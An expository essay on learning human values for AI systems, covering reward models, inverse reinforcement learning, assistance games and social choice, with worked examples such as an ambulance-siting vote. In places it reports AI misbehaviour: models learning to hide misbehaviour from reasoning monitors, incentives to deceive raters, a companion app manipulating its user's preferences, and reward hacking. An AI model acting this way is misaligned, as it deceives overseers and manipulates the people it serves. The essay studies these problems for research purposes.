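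The model makes testable predictions. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C equally often, A must score 1 more than B and B 1 more than C, so raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences might instead be circular, with raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. No set of scores fits that pattern. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

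Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that ideal training with unlimited data recovers the raters' true probabilities, for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data, if some set of scores reproduces those probabilities. Otherwise, they show, it recovers the closest fit the model allows. When raters disagree with one another, the single score also contains a rule for weighing their views, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens to a hidden social welfare function.

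Here the substitution check reverses every comparison in the data, as if the raters had always preferred the other answer. The scores −*r* then fit the reversed data exactly as well as *r* fitted the original. A developer who saw only how well the scores fitted could not tell which raters had supplied the comparisons.

Comparisons also don't record how good either answer was. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If a rater has to choose between two dangerous recipes, the data record which one the rater disliked less, but not that the rater would have rejected both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measurement.

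### When training overshoots

A proxy may work well until a system is heavily optimised to score well on it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give medical advice. Its raters like accurate answers, but they also favour confident-sounding ones without quite noticing. The reward model scores each answer as accuracy plus half of confidence, with accuracy capped at 10. Users are less likely to seek a second opinion when the advice sounds certain, so the real help they get is accuracy minus a quarter of confidence.

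| Stage of training | Accuracy | Confidence | Reward model's score | Real help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Very heavy | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

At first, training improves both the chatbot's score and the help it gives. Once its answers are as accurate as it can make them, it can raise its score only by sounding more certain.

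Großmann cites the two standard results on this problem, *proxy over-optimisation*. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved that maximising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found experimentally that performance on a "gold" standard first rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. Großmann also cites 2025 research on a newer form of the problem. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can teach the model to hide the misbehaviour.

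Developers usually limit the damage by subtracting a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers move away from those of an earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that this discourages the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In the example, a large enough penalty might stop training near the second row. It would do so because the answers had changed a lot, without measuring whether they were getting worse.

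The last column of the table exists only because the example stipulates what real help is. Gao and colleagues also had to stipulate a gold standard, and used a separate reward model in place of people's judgement. Skalse and colleagues likewise compare two reward functions in their theorem and call one of them true. If the medical company's true aim were to sell subscriptions, its engineers could put subscription revenue in the last column and find the same rise and fall. Fixing the over-optimisation would then make the chatbot sell more subscriptions.

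### Assistance games

Raters can also reward an answer because it fooled them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this gives a system trained on ratings an incentive to deceive, and that such training discourages it from asking what the user meant. They favour *assistance games*, in which the system's reward is the user's actual reward, not the user's opinion of its work.

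*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory behind the off-switch game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation, both their actions, and the human's preferences, θ. Only the human knows θ. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would learn to bring that person coffee, whereas one that copied the person's reward would try to get coffee for itself.

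Because both players want the robot to learn, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.53 and the robot starts with no information about which item is worth more.

- If the human makes two paperclips, as someone working alone would, the robot concludes that paperclips are better and makes 90 more. The 92 paperclips are worth 48.8.
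- If the human makes one of each, a robot that expects to be taught concludes that the two are worth about the same. It makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51.

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as they would without a learner watching, so it misses the benefit of the second demonstration.

For years, researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds. Laidlaw and colleagues solved one in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human player sees a plan of a house, and the assistant must infer it from the player's actions. With a simulated player, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house, cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158, and raised the share of the plan completed from 71% to 80%. It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When a player broke a block because a wall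 was too high, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall.

The values are chosen before the game begins, when the human receives θ. In Minecraft, the experimenters supplied the plan. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a more recent study of such games, also assumes that the human knows the objective. The theory allows any θ in the set of possible preferences. An assistant helping one player wall in another would therefore earn a point for every block correctly placed around the victim. If a player has not yet decided what would be good to build, there is no θ for the assistant to discover.

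### One behaviour, opposite wishes

All these methods rely on a roughly correct model of how people turn wishes into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits the observed behaviour π.

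Consider a dispatcher who always sends the ambulance to the patient with the bigger bill. Four explanations fit equally well:

| What the dispatcher wants | How the dispatcher chooses |
| --- | --- |
| As much revenue as possible | Picks the best option |
| As little revenue as possible | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Goes to the bigger bill regardless of any wish |
| To save lives | Mistakes a big bill for a sign of urgency |

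To construct the second explanation, define the planner −*p* as one that does with any reward what *p* would do with the opposite reward. Then −*p* acting on −*R* does exactly what *p* does with *R*, because the two reversals cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity about closed bridges. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward up to a constant, but that proof assumes the planner is known.

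If the largest possible loss is 100 points, then whatever the learner does, it loses at least 50 points under at least one reward that fits all the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, favours the wrong explanations of behaviour. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Simplicity in this sense cannot be relied on to rule out the explanation that a dispatcher wants to lose money and always fails.

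A planner and a reward together determine behaviour, so no pair that produces a person's behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A few extra lines turn that description into a planner that ignores its reward, which is set to zero. Another short addition to the description gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises it. A third pair negates that reward and has the planner minimise it. All three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

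A sensible pair probably has to be longer, because it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would need to include the size of the effect for each product.

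Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to describe, an empty explanation adds 100, and the sensible one adds 10,000. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would rate the sensible one 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the empty one. Even if it found the sensible pair, the reversed version would be about as short, so simplicity would not distinguish a dispatcher who wanted to save patients from one who wanted to lose them.

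Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but acknowledge that they only conjecture that sensible ones are longer. Their evidence is that ideas of what counts as rational differ between cultures, between individuals and even in the same person on different occasions. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible pair would only be as simple as explanations that make no sense, so simplicity could not single it out.

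### What somebody has to assume

People correctly guess what others want every day, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these *normative assumptions*. A learner also needs some normative assumptions to infer people's values from their behaviour.

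A designer could start with the obvious assumption that people usually do things that help them get what they want. This rules out the dispatcher who always fails and the one who wants nothing, but not the one who wants revenue or the one who misreads bills, because both are doing their best. To choose between the remaining two, the designer could assume that emergency workers want to save lives, or that employees want what their employer wants. The data fit both assumptions, but each would give the town a different dispatch program.

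Examining a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour might help reveal what they value. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would differ. Someone could read the steps of that reasoning in a program if its labels mean what they seem to, but nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain.

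Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. With that assumption alone, the learner could still mistake a perfect planner for a perfectly bad one, so they added either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some tasks. In tests with simulated people on small maps, learning the bias helped somewhat, but it required replacing an exact planner with a neural network, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. The version with known rewards also needs somebody to supply the correct rewards for those tasks.

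Economists often fix one value by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers assumed that quitting a story is worth zero and calculated the value of each chapter from there. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit every choice perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

A nearly correct assumption may not be good enough either. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that for the standard models of choice, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can leave the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case result. The models that allow for noisy choices tolerate several other kinds of error.

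People are also known to discount inconsistently. When offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, most people wait for the $110. Thirty days later, some of them take $100 now instead of $110 tomorrow. No constant daily discount factor γ fits both choices, because the first requires γ to be above 100/110, or about 0.909, and the second requires it to be below that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount in such ways, IRL generally can't infer enough to find the policy that is best for them. Before IRL could help, someone would have to decide whether the patient choice or the impatient one shows what the person wants.

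### From choices to values

Three gaps separate a person's behaviour from a good objective. A tired dispatcher may press the wrong button, so their behaviour differs from their preference. They may prefer jobs that end near home but be ashamed to learn that this had decided who got an ambulance, so their preference differs from their considered values. And even after calm, informed reflection, they may still believe that villagers' lives matter less than townspeople's, a considered value that few people would call worth holding.

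IRL, reward models and assistance games all try to narrow the gap between behaviour and preference. Suppose a learned reward has a 90% chance of matching the dispatcher's preferences, that if so, those preferences have an 80% chance of matching the dispatcher's considered values, and that if both match, those values have a 70% chance of being worth holding. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A learning method that always matched the dispatcher's preferences would raise it only to 56%.

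Better evidence about what the dispatcher thinks after reflection could narrow the gap between preferences and considered values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences represent human values only in a limited way. Two dispatchers might both send the ambulance to call 1, one because that patient is sicker and the other because the patient is a friend. They have the same preference between these calls, but they would disagree if the friend had only a sprained ankle.

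Großmann cites a 2026 proposal that AI systems should weigh factors as a person does, not just predict which option the person will choose. Such a system could distinguish between the two dispatchers. It would also give the second dispatcher a program that looked after the dispatcher's friends just as the dispatcher would.

### Preferences that the system can change

The theory of assistance games treats θ as fixed. But Großmann, citing Carroll and colleagues (2024), warns that an AI system may change the preferences by which people later judge it. For example, people who use AI every day may come to accept that it should act more independently.

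A system that is trying to satisfy its user may even have an incentive to do this. Consider a companion app whose user enjoys gardening. Leaving the user alone is worth 10 points. The app could instead persuade the user to want nothing but short videos, which it can supply without limit. Judged by the user's original wishes, the new life is worth 9.5. Judged by the new wishes, it is worth 100. If the app thinks there is even a 1% chance that the new wishes are the ones that count, persuasion is worth

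0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

which is more than 10, so it persuades the user. Armstrong and Mindermann derive this result in general form, and add that the app has still more reason to interfere if the user is bad at getting what they want. They call it the darker side of the argument that a robot should not always obey an irrational person.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override if it puts people in a situation where they do badly by their own reward. Under this definition, the videos are an override if the gardener's original reward is the right one, but so is failing to make somebody perfectly rational, because that person does worse than they could. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A designer who wanted the app to inform its user without manipulating them would have to define the difference.

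### The case for learning anyway

Defenders of value learning can point out that hand-written rewards are often worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up, so it maximises its reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Nobody knows how to write a complete reward for clearing a table or scrambling an egg, though most people can show a robot how to do it. When people broadly know what they want but can't write it down, learning from them will usually match their intentions better than a hand-written rule, and the results from Google Maps and Minecraft support this.

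A learned objective can also keep up with moral change. Großmann notes that decades ago many people held views on gender and sexuality that many now find unacceptable. An objective written down then would still contain those views, whereas a reward model refitted every year would have changed along with its raters. This is a serious advantage, especially for a system that might stay in use for a long time.

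How far refitting a reward model to new ratings helps depends on which way opinion moves. If 90% of raters prefer an answer that insults a minority, the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 2.2 points above the respectful alternative. If that share later falls to 10%, the refitted model scores the insult about 2.2 points below. But if society became crueller, the next update would make the reward model crueller too. And while 90% of raters still preferred the insult, the model would treat the 10% who objected as noise around the majority's view, even if they were right. A developer who wanted to follow only improvements would have to decide whether a change in opinion was an improvement before refitting the model.

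## Combining the values of many people

Treating disagreement among raters as noise makes sense if some of them misread the question. But if they want different things, training a reward model combines their values into one objective, much as an election combines votes. *Social choice theory* is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision.

### Decisions that come before the count

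Some proposals in AI ethics would have a system follow the combined views of society, so that its designers don't impose their own. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that society has no single combined view for a machine to find. The result depends on three decisions:

- *Standing*: whose values count
- *Measurement*: how to find out what those values are
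- *Aggregation*: how to combine them

Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving fast saves them time, while the extra pollution mostly affects everyone else. The car could learn its passengers' wishes perfectly and still ignore everyone outside it. In other cases, it is harder to say who should count. Leaving out children under 15 excludes about a quarter of humanity. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, but no one can survey them. Baum also considers violent criminals, animals and AI systems themselves.

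The way a system measures people's values can change the result even if everybody agrees on whose values count. A driver who speeds every morning may sincerely support lower speed limits, so a system that watches the driver would learn different values from one that asks.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any process for deciding who gets a vote needs some voters to begin with. As Baum points out, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

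### Where should the ambulance wait?

Suppose a town and its villages share one ambulance and have to decide where it waits between calls. It could wait in the town centre (A), at a crossroads outside town (B) or in the furthest village (C). The townspeople (55% of the population) rank the places A, B, C, and the villagers (45%) rank them B, C, A.

If people vote on two places at a time, A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%. But the town could instead add up each place's share of the vote in these contests:

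| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: town centre | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B: crossroads | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C: furthest village | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Now B wins. This method, the *Borda count*, favours widely acceptable options, and nobody ranks the crossroads last. Both methods are reasonable, and the choice between them determines where the ambulance waits. The result also depends on standing, or who gets a vote. If the villagers had no vote, A would win under both methods.

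Under the Borda count, whether A or B wins depends on whether C is on the list, even though nobody ranks C first. If the town takes C off, A beats B by 0.55 to 0.45.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that flaws of this kind are unavoidable. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and asked for three things:

- If everybody ranks X above Y, so does the group.
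- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule can satisfy all three requirements, a result known as *Arrow's theorem*. The Borda count fails the requirement about X and Y. Voting on two options at a time satisfies it, but may not produce a ranking. For example, if a third of the people rank the places A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

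Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order in which people rank the options. A rule that also counts how much each person would gain can avoid the theorem, but someone must then decide how to compare one person's gain with another's.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley thought that Arrow's constraints might not apply to AI systems, but he was more concerned about similar theorems in population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem, because the learned ranking will also lead to at least one of the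 six.

Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty, and calculated how much uncertainty they need. Suppose four appealing principles form a circle, requiring X to be better than W, Y better than X, Z better than Y, and W better than Z. Any complete ranking violates at least one of them. If a system spreads its confidence over several rankings, the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 1, so the system has at least a 25% chance of violating one particular principle.

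A system that is uncertain about its objective could ask people before acting, and Eckersley conjectured that it would also be less inclined to take power from them. But being uncertain doesn't make its objective good, because all the options it is considering could be bad. For example, a dispatcher might be unsure whether to favour the richest patients or the mayor's friends.

### The voting rule inside preference training

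Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under ideal conditions a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options exactly as the Borda count, a voting rule, does. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the options, and a model that can give each option any score.

The ambulance example shows why. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons, the scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model predicts that people will prefer B to A 63% of the time, although only 45% do, and B to C 82% of the time, although everyone does. These errors cancel out, since 0.63 + 0.82 = 1.45, which is B's total in the table. The best fit always matches each option's total in this way. A higher score also means a higher predicted total, so the scores put the options in Borda order.

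A chatbot trained on this reward model would learn to recommend the crossroads. Developers often simplify their data first by replacing each set of votes with the majority's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this changes the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the chatbot's recommendation from the crossroads to the town centre.

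The list of candidate answers also affects which one wins. Language models often generate many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the list had nine nearly identical versions of "town centre", each preferred to any other version half the time. Each version would total 5.10 and the crossroads 5.05, so the town centre would win the Borda count even though nobody's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a designer still has to choose how to measure closeness.

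Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain by lying. If all the townspeople pretended to rank the crossroads last, its total would fall to 0.90 and the town centre would win with 1.10. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) considers manipulation on a larger scale, in which people change society's values to bias the AI systems that follow those values.

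### Overruling everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests preference training against two *axioms*, or formal requirements for a good voting rule. *Pareto optimality*, which comes from Arrow, requires X to rank above Y if everyone prefers X to Y. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

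In the ambulance example, the majority's ranking is A, B, C. The Borda count puts B first, so it violates majority consistency, but it respects the unanimous preference for B over C.

Real reward models may not do even that. They have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't give each answer a score of its own. Ge and colleagues studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness. They proved that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods can produce models that violate both axioms. Such a model can rank Y above X even though everyone prefers X, because the same weights have to fit every comparison and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that found the same failure in more complex models.

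The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It respects every unanimous preference and otherwise favours options that win more majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the standard method does.

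### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which spares most users a small annoyance but may leave the others not knowing how to afford college.

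Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grants and 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grants is then worth 9.2 points per user on average. If the 20% gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 80% of users would choose not to hear about the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by their average value, however much data it has.

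They also built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which helps to show where raters disagree. They tested it on data from raters who had judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of a set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's rules. Scoring answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about which answers were helpful. This method comes close to giving a strongly opposed minority a veto. Most people would accept such a veto on bomb recipes, but probably not on any mention of evolution.

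Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare preference training can lose. In their model, each person values each answer at between 0 and 1. A method's *distortion* is

highest possible average value ÷ average value the method achieves

for the population in which the method does worst. A distortion of 5 means that in some population, people get only a fifth of what they could have had.

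The bounds depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 10, a person who values one answer at 0.6 and another at 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time. As β rises, people choose the better answer almost every time whether they prefer it slightly or strongly, so their choices reveal less about how much they care. For large β and unlimited data, the distortion is:

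| Method | Free to change the model | Must stay close to the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard preference training | at least about β, at most a multiple of β² | grows at least exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

*Nash learning* trains a model to give answers that no rival set of answers would beat in a head-to-head vote. The model would always recommend the town centre in the ambulance example, and would recommend each place a third of the time in the three-way circle. Developers normally keep a model close to its starting point, so the right-hand column is closer to practice. The unlimited distortion in that column can arise when the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

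These are worst cases, and in a particular population the Borda count may do better than Nash learning. Suppose the townspeople value the town centre at 1 and the crossroads at 0.9, while the villagers value the crossroads at 1 and the town centre at 0. The average value across everyone is then about 0.95 for the crossroads and 0.55 for the town centre.

Using distortion as the measure also assumes that the average is what matters. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. They cite results showing that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can reliably tell which of two such answers is better by a more egalitarian standard. Two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions. A developer who asks each rater a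 single question may therefore have ruled out an egalitarian objective without intending to.

### What a fair rule can't guarantee

All these theorems describe how a rule treats whatever preferences it receives. To apply the substitution check, suppose migrant workers live in a camp just outside the town and have no vote. Every voter would rather the ambulance never went there. Pareto optimality then requires the group ranking to put abandoning the camp above serving it, so a rule that protected the workers would violate the axiom. Giving the workers a vote would end the unanimity, but if they were 2% of the voters, they would still lose a majority vote.

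Counting votes magnifies whatever tendency people already have, which weakens the reply that large groups tend to judge well. If 1,001 people choose between two policies, and each independently has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, but if each person's chance is 49%, that falls to about 26%. This effect is less reliable when people share a prejudice or read the same propaganda. Baum adds that calling the crowd's choice "better" requires a standard from outside the crowd.

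People may have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not they choose well. Baum treats this as a separate argument for social choice, and I think it is the stronger one.

 It also applies to the workers in the camp, because the ambulance's route affects them as much as anyone.

### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave. They came from more than 50 countries, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). This survey found the 80% agreement with the Model Spec mentioned earlier, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase reports that the changes included its guidelines on political content.

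This exercise involved all three of Baum's decisions. On standing, how OpenAI found the participants is a bigger concern than their number, because a random sample of 1,000 people would estimate an 80% agreement rate to within about 2.5 points. On measurement, people ranked sample answers, and their rankings may not show what rules they would write themselves. On aggregation, a company that wanted to serve everyone would need to know more than the average, because 80% agreement could mean that everyone agrees with four fifths of the rankings or that a fifth of the people agree with none of them.

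The participants advised OpenAI and did not govern it. OpenAI writes the Spec, so it decides which disagreements lead to changes.

### Aligned for whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to call a complex system simply "aligned", and that people should instead ask whether it is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". A system could have exactly the objective its developer wanted and be completely transparent, yet still serve one group at another's expense.

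LaCroix distinguishes a system's *shareholders*, who build, run, regulate, use or profit from it, from its *stakeholders*, whom it affects. Some people are both, but predictive policing software shows what can happen when the people affected are not also shareholders. The software learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled before, so it may keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. The residents, who have the most at stake, have the least opportunity to correct it.

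LaCroix also argues that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail, because people share hardly any specific values. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a rule, the chance that all would accept it would be about 0.004%. This is a good argument against waiting for unanimity, but voting rules exist because people have to make decisions without it. More importantly, LaCroix argues that a vote leaves some people with a system that isn't aligned with them, and that they need institutions where they can contest it.

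### Has the choice only moved?

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) call social choice "especially suitable" for aligning AI with many people who want different things. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory that a developer could install, and a developer who consults no one still has to choose some values. Fair aggregation at least gives other people a part in the choice, and researchers can study its rules mathematically.

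Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik reply in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that aggregation "merely relocates" the moral choice, often to a place where it is harder to see. Somebody still decides who takes part, how to record their views and which rule to combine them with. Großmann makes a similar objection to proposals that would justify an AI system's principles by a fair process, since somebody has to define what counts as fair.

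The ambulance example partly supports both views. Everyone prefers B to C, so any rule that respects unanimity rejects C, and no designer has to make that choice for them. But the choice between A and B becomes a choice between voting rules. Townspeople who know the rankings will want majority votes, and villagers will want the Borda count, so they are no closer to agreement.

The town and the villages might find it easier to agree on a rule for thousands of future decisions, because neither group could predict which rule would favour it each time. This is an advantage for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, but it is much weaker for a permanent minority. If every dispute divides the town from the villages, the villagers can predict that they will lose every majority vote.

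Kevin Baum and Slavkovik also point out that some decisions needn't be collective. If someone considers nudity wrong, their phone can block such pictures for them without blocking them for everyone else. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even a modest protection for personal choices of this kind can conflict with Pareto optimality. Other decisions have to be collective, such as where to station an ambulance.

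They would still allow aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge and revise them. The villagers could then see that the ambulance waits in town because of the voting rule. They could ask for a different rule, but whoever runs the dispatch system would still decide whether to change it.

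## Choosing the values, and whether the choice can wait

The villagers can prove facts about their voting rule, such as that it never picks a place if everyone prefers another. To prove that the rule is better, they also need a premise about what makes a voting rule good, and the townspeople may reject it. In 1739, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. This is now called the *is-ought gap*, and Spizzirri notes in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that nobody has found a widely accepted way to close it.

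### Could a guarantee show that an objective is good?

The substitution check explains why a cleverer proof won't close the gap. Whether an argument is logically valid doesn't depend on what a word like "good" means, so a valid argument stays valid if somebody replaces "good" with another adjective throughout. Consider this argument:

1. The dispatcher always sends the ambulance where it raises survival most.
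2. Therefore, the dispatcher's objective is good.

Line 1 doesn't contain the word "good", so replacing "good" with "bad" leaves it unchanged. If line 2 followed from line 1 by logic alone, "the dispatcher's objective is bad" would therefore follow too. An objective can't be both good and bad overall, so neither conclusion follows from line 1. The same is true of any number of purely factual premises, including stability proofs and compliance scores.

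Adding the premise that an objective is good if it raises survival most makes the argument valid. A computer could check the new proof, and it would guarantee goodness for anyone who accepted the premise. But an owner who thinks a company should serve its shareholders could prove the revenue rule good just as rigorously from a different premise. Defining "good" as "what most people prefer" is also a premise, and anyone who thinks most people are wrong will reject it.

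Gabriel applies this to systems that learn from people. Records of what people choose or believe contain facts about those people, who could be mistaken. If a system learns from a moral expert, somebody has to identify the expert. If it learns from everyone, somebody has to decide whether to include sociopaths and fundamentalists.

*Moral realists* hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, finding a good objective is an estimation problem. Spizzirri replies that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and that believing such facts exist doesn't tell us how to find them. *Constructivists* hold that moral truths are whatever a certain rational procedure would produce, so a designer could encode the procedure and let it supply the values. But constructivists disagree about the procedure, and no record of human behaviour can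 show which of them is right.

### What people would want if they knew more

One proposal is to have a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

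Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky describes three things that make a wish harder to extrapolate:

- *Spread*: how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is
- *Muddle*: how far it contradicts itself
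- *Distance*: how hard it would be to explain to the person today

A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

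Some disagreements about the ambulance might disappear under this treatment. A townsperson who opposes the crossroads because they think the villages are almost empty is like Fred, and a census would change their mind. Another knows the figures but cares more about neighbours. They might feel differently after ten years of living among villagers, or ten years of quarrelling with them, so the result could depend on which ten years the AI imagined.

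The programmers must write the first procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, which Yudkowsky calls the *initial dynamic*. It doesn't have to be perfect, because it could later rewrite itself if people would want that. But Yudkowsky accepts that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that different starting procedures may lead to different final ones. The programmers also decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky starts from the people now alive, so animals would matter only as far as those people would want them to.

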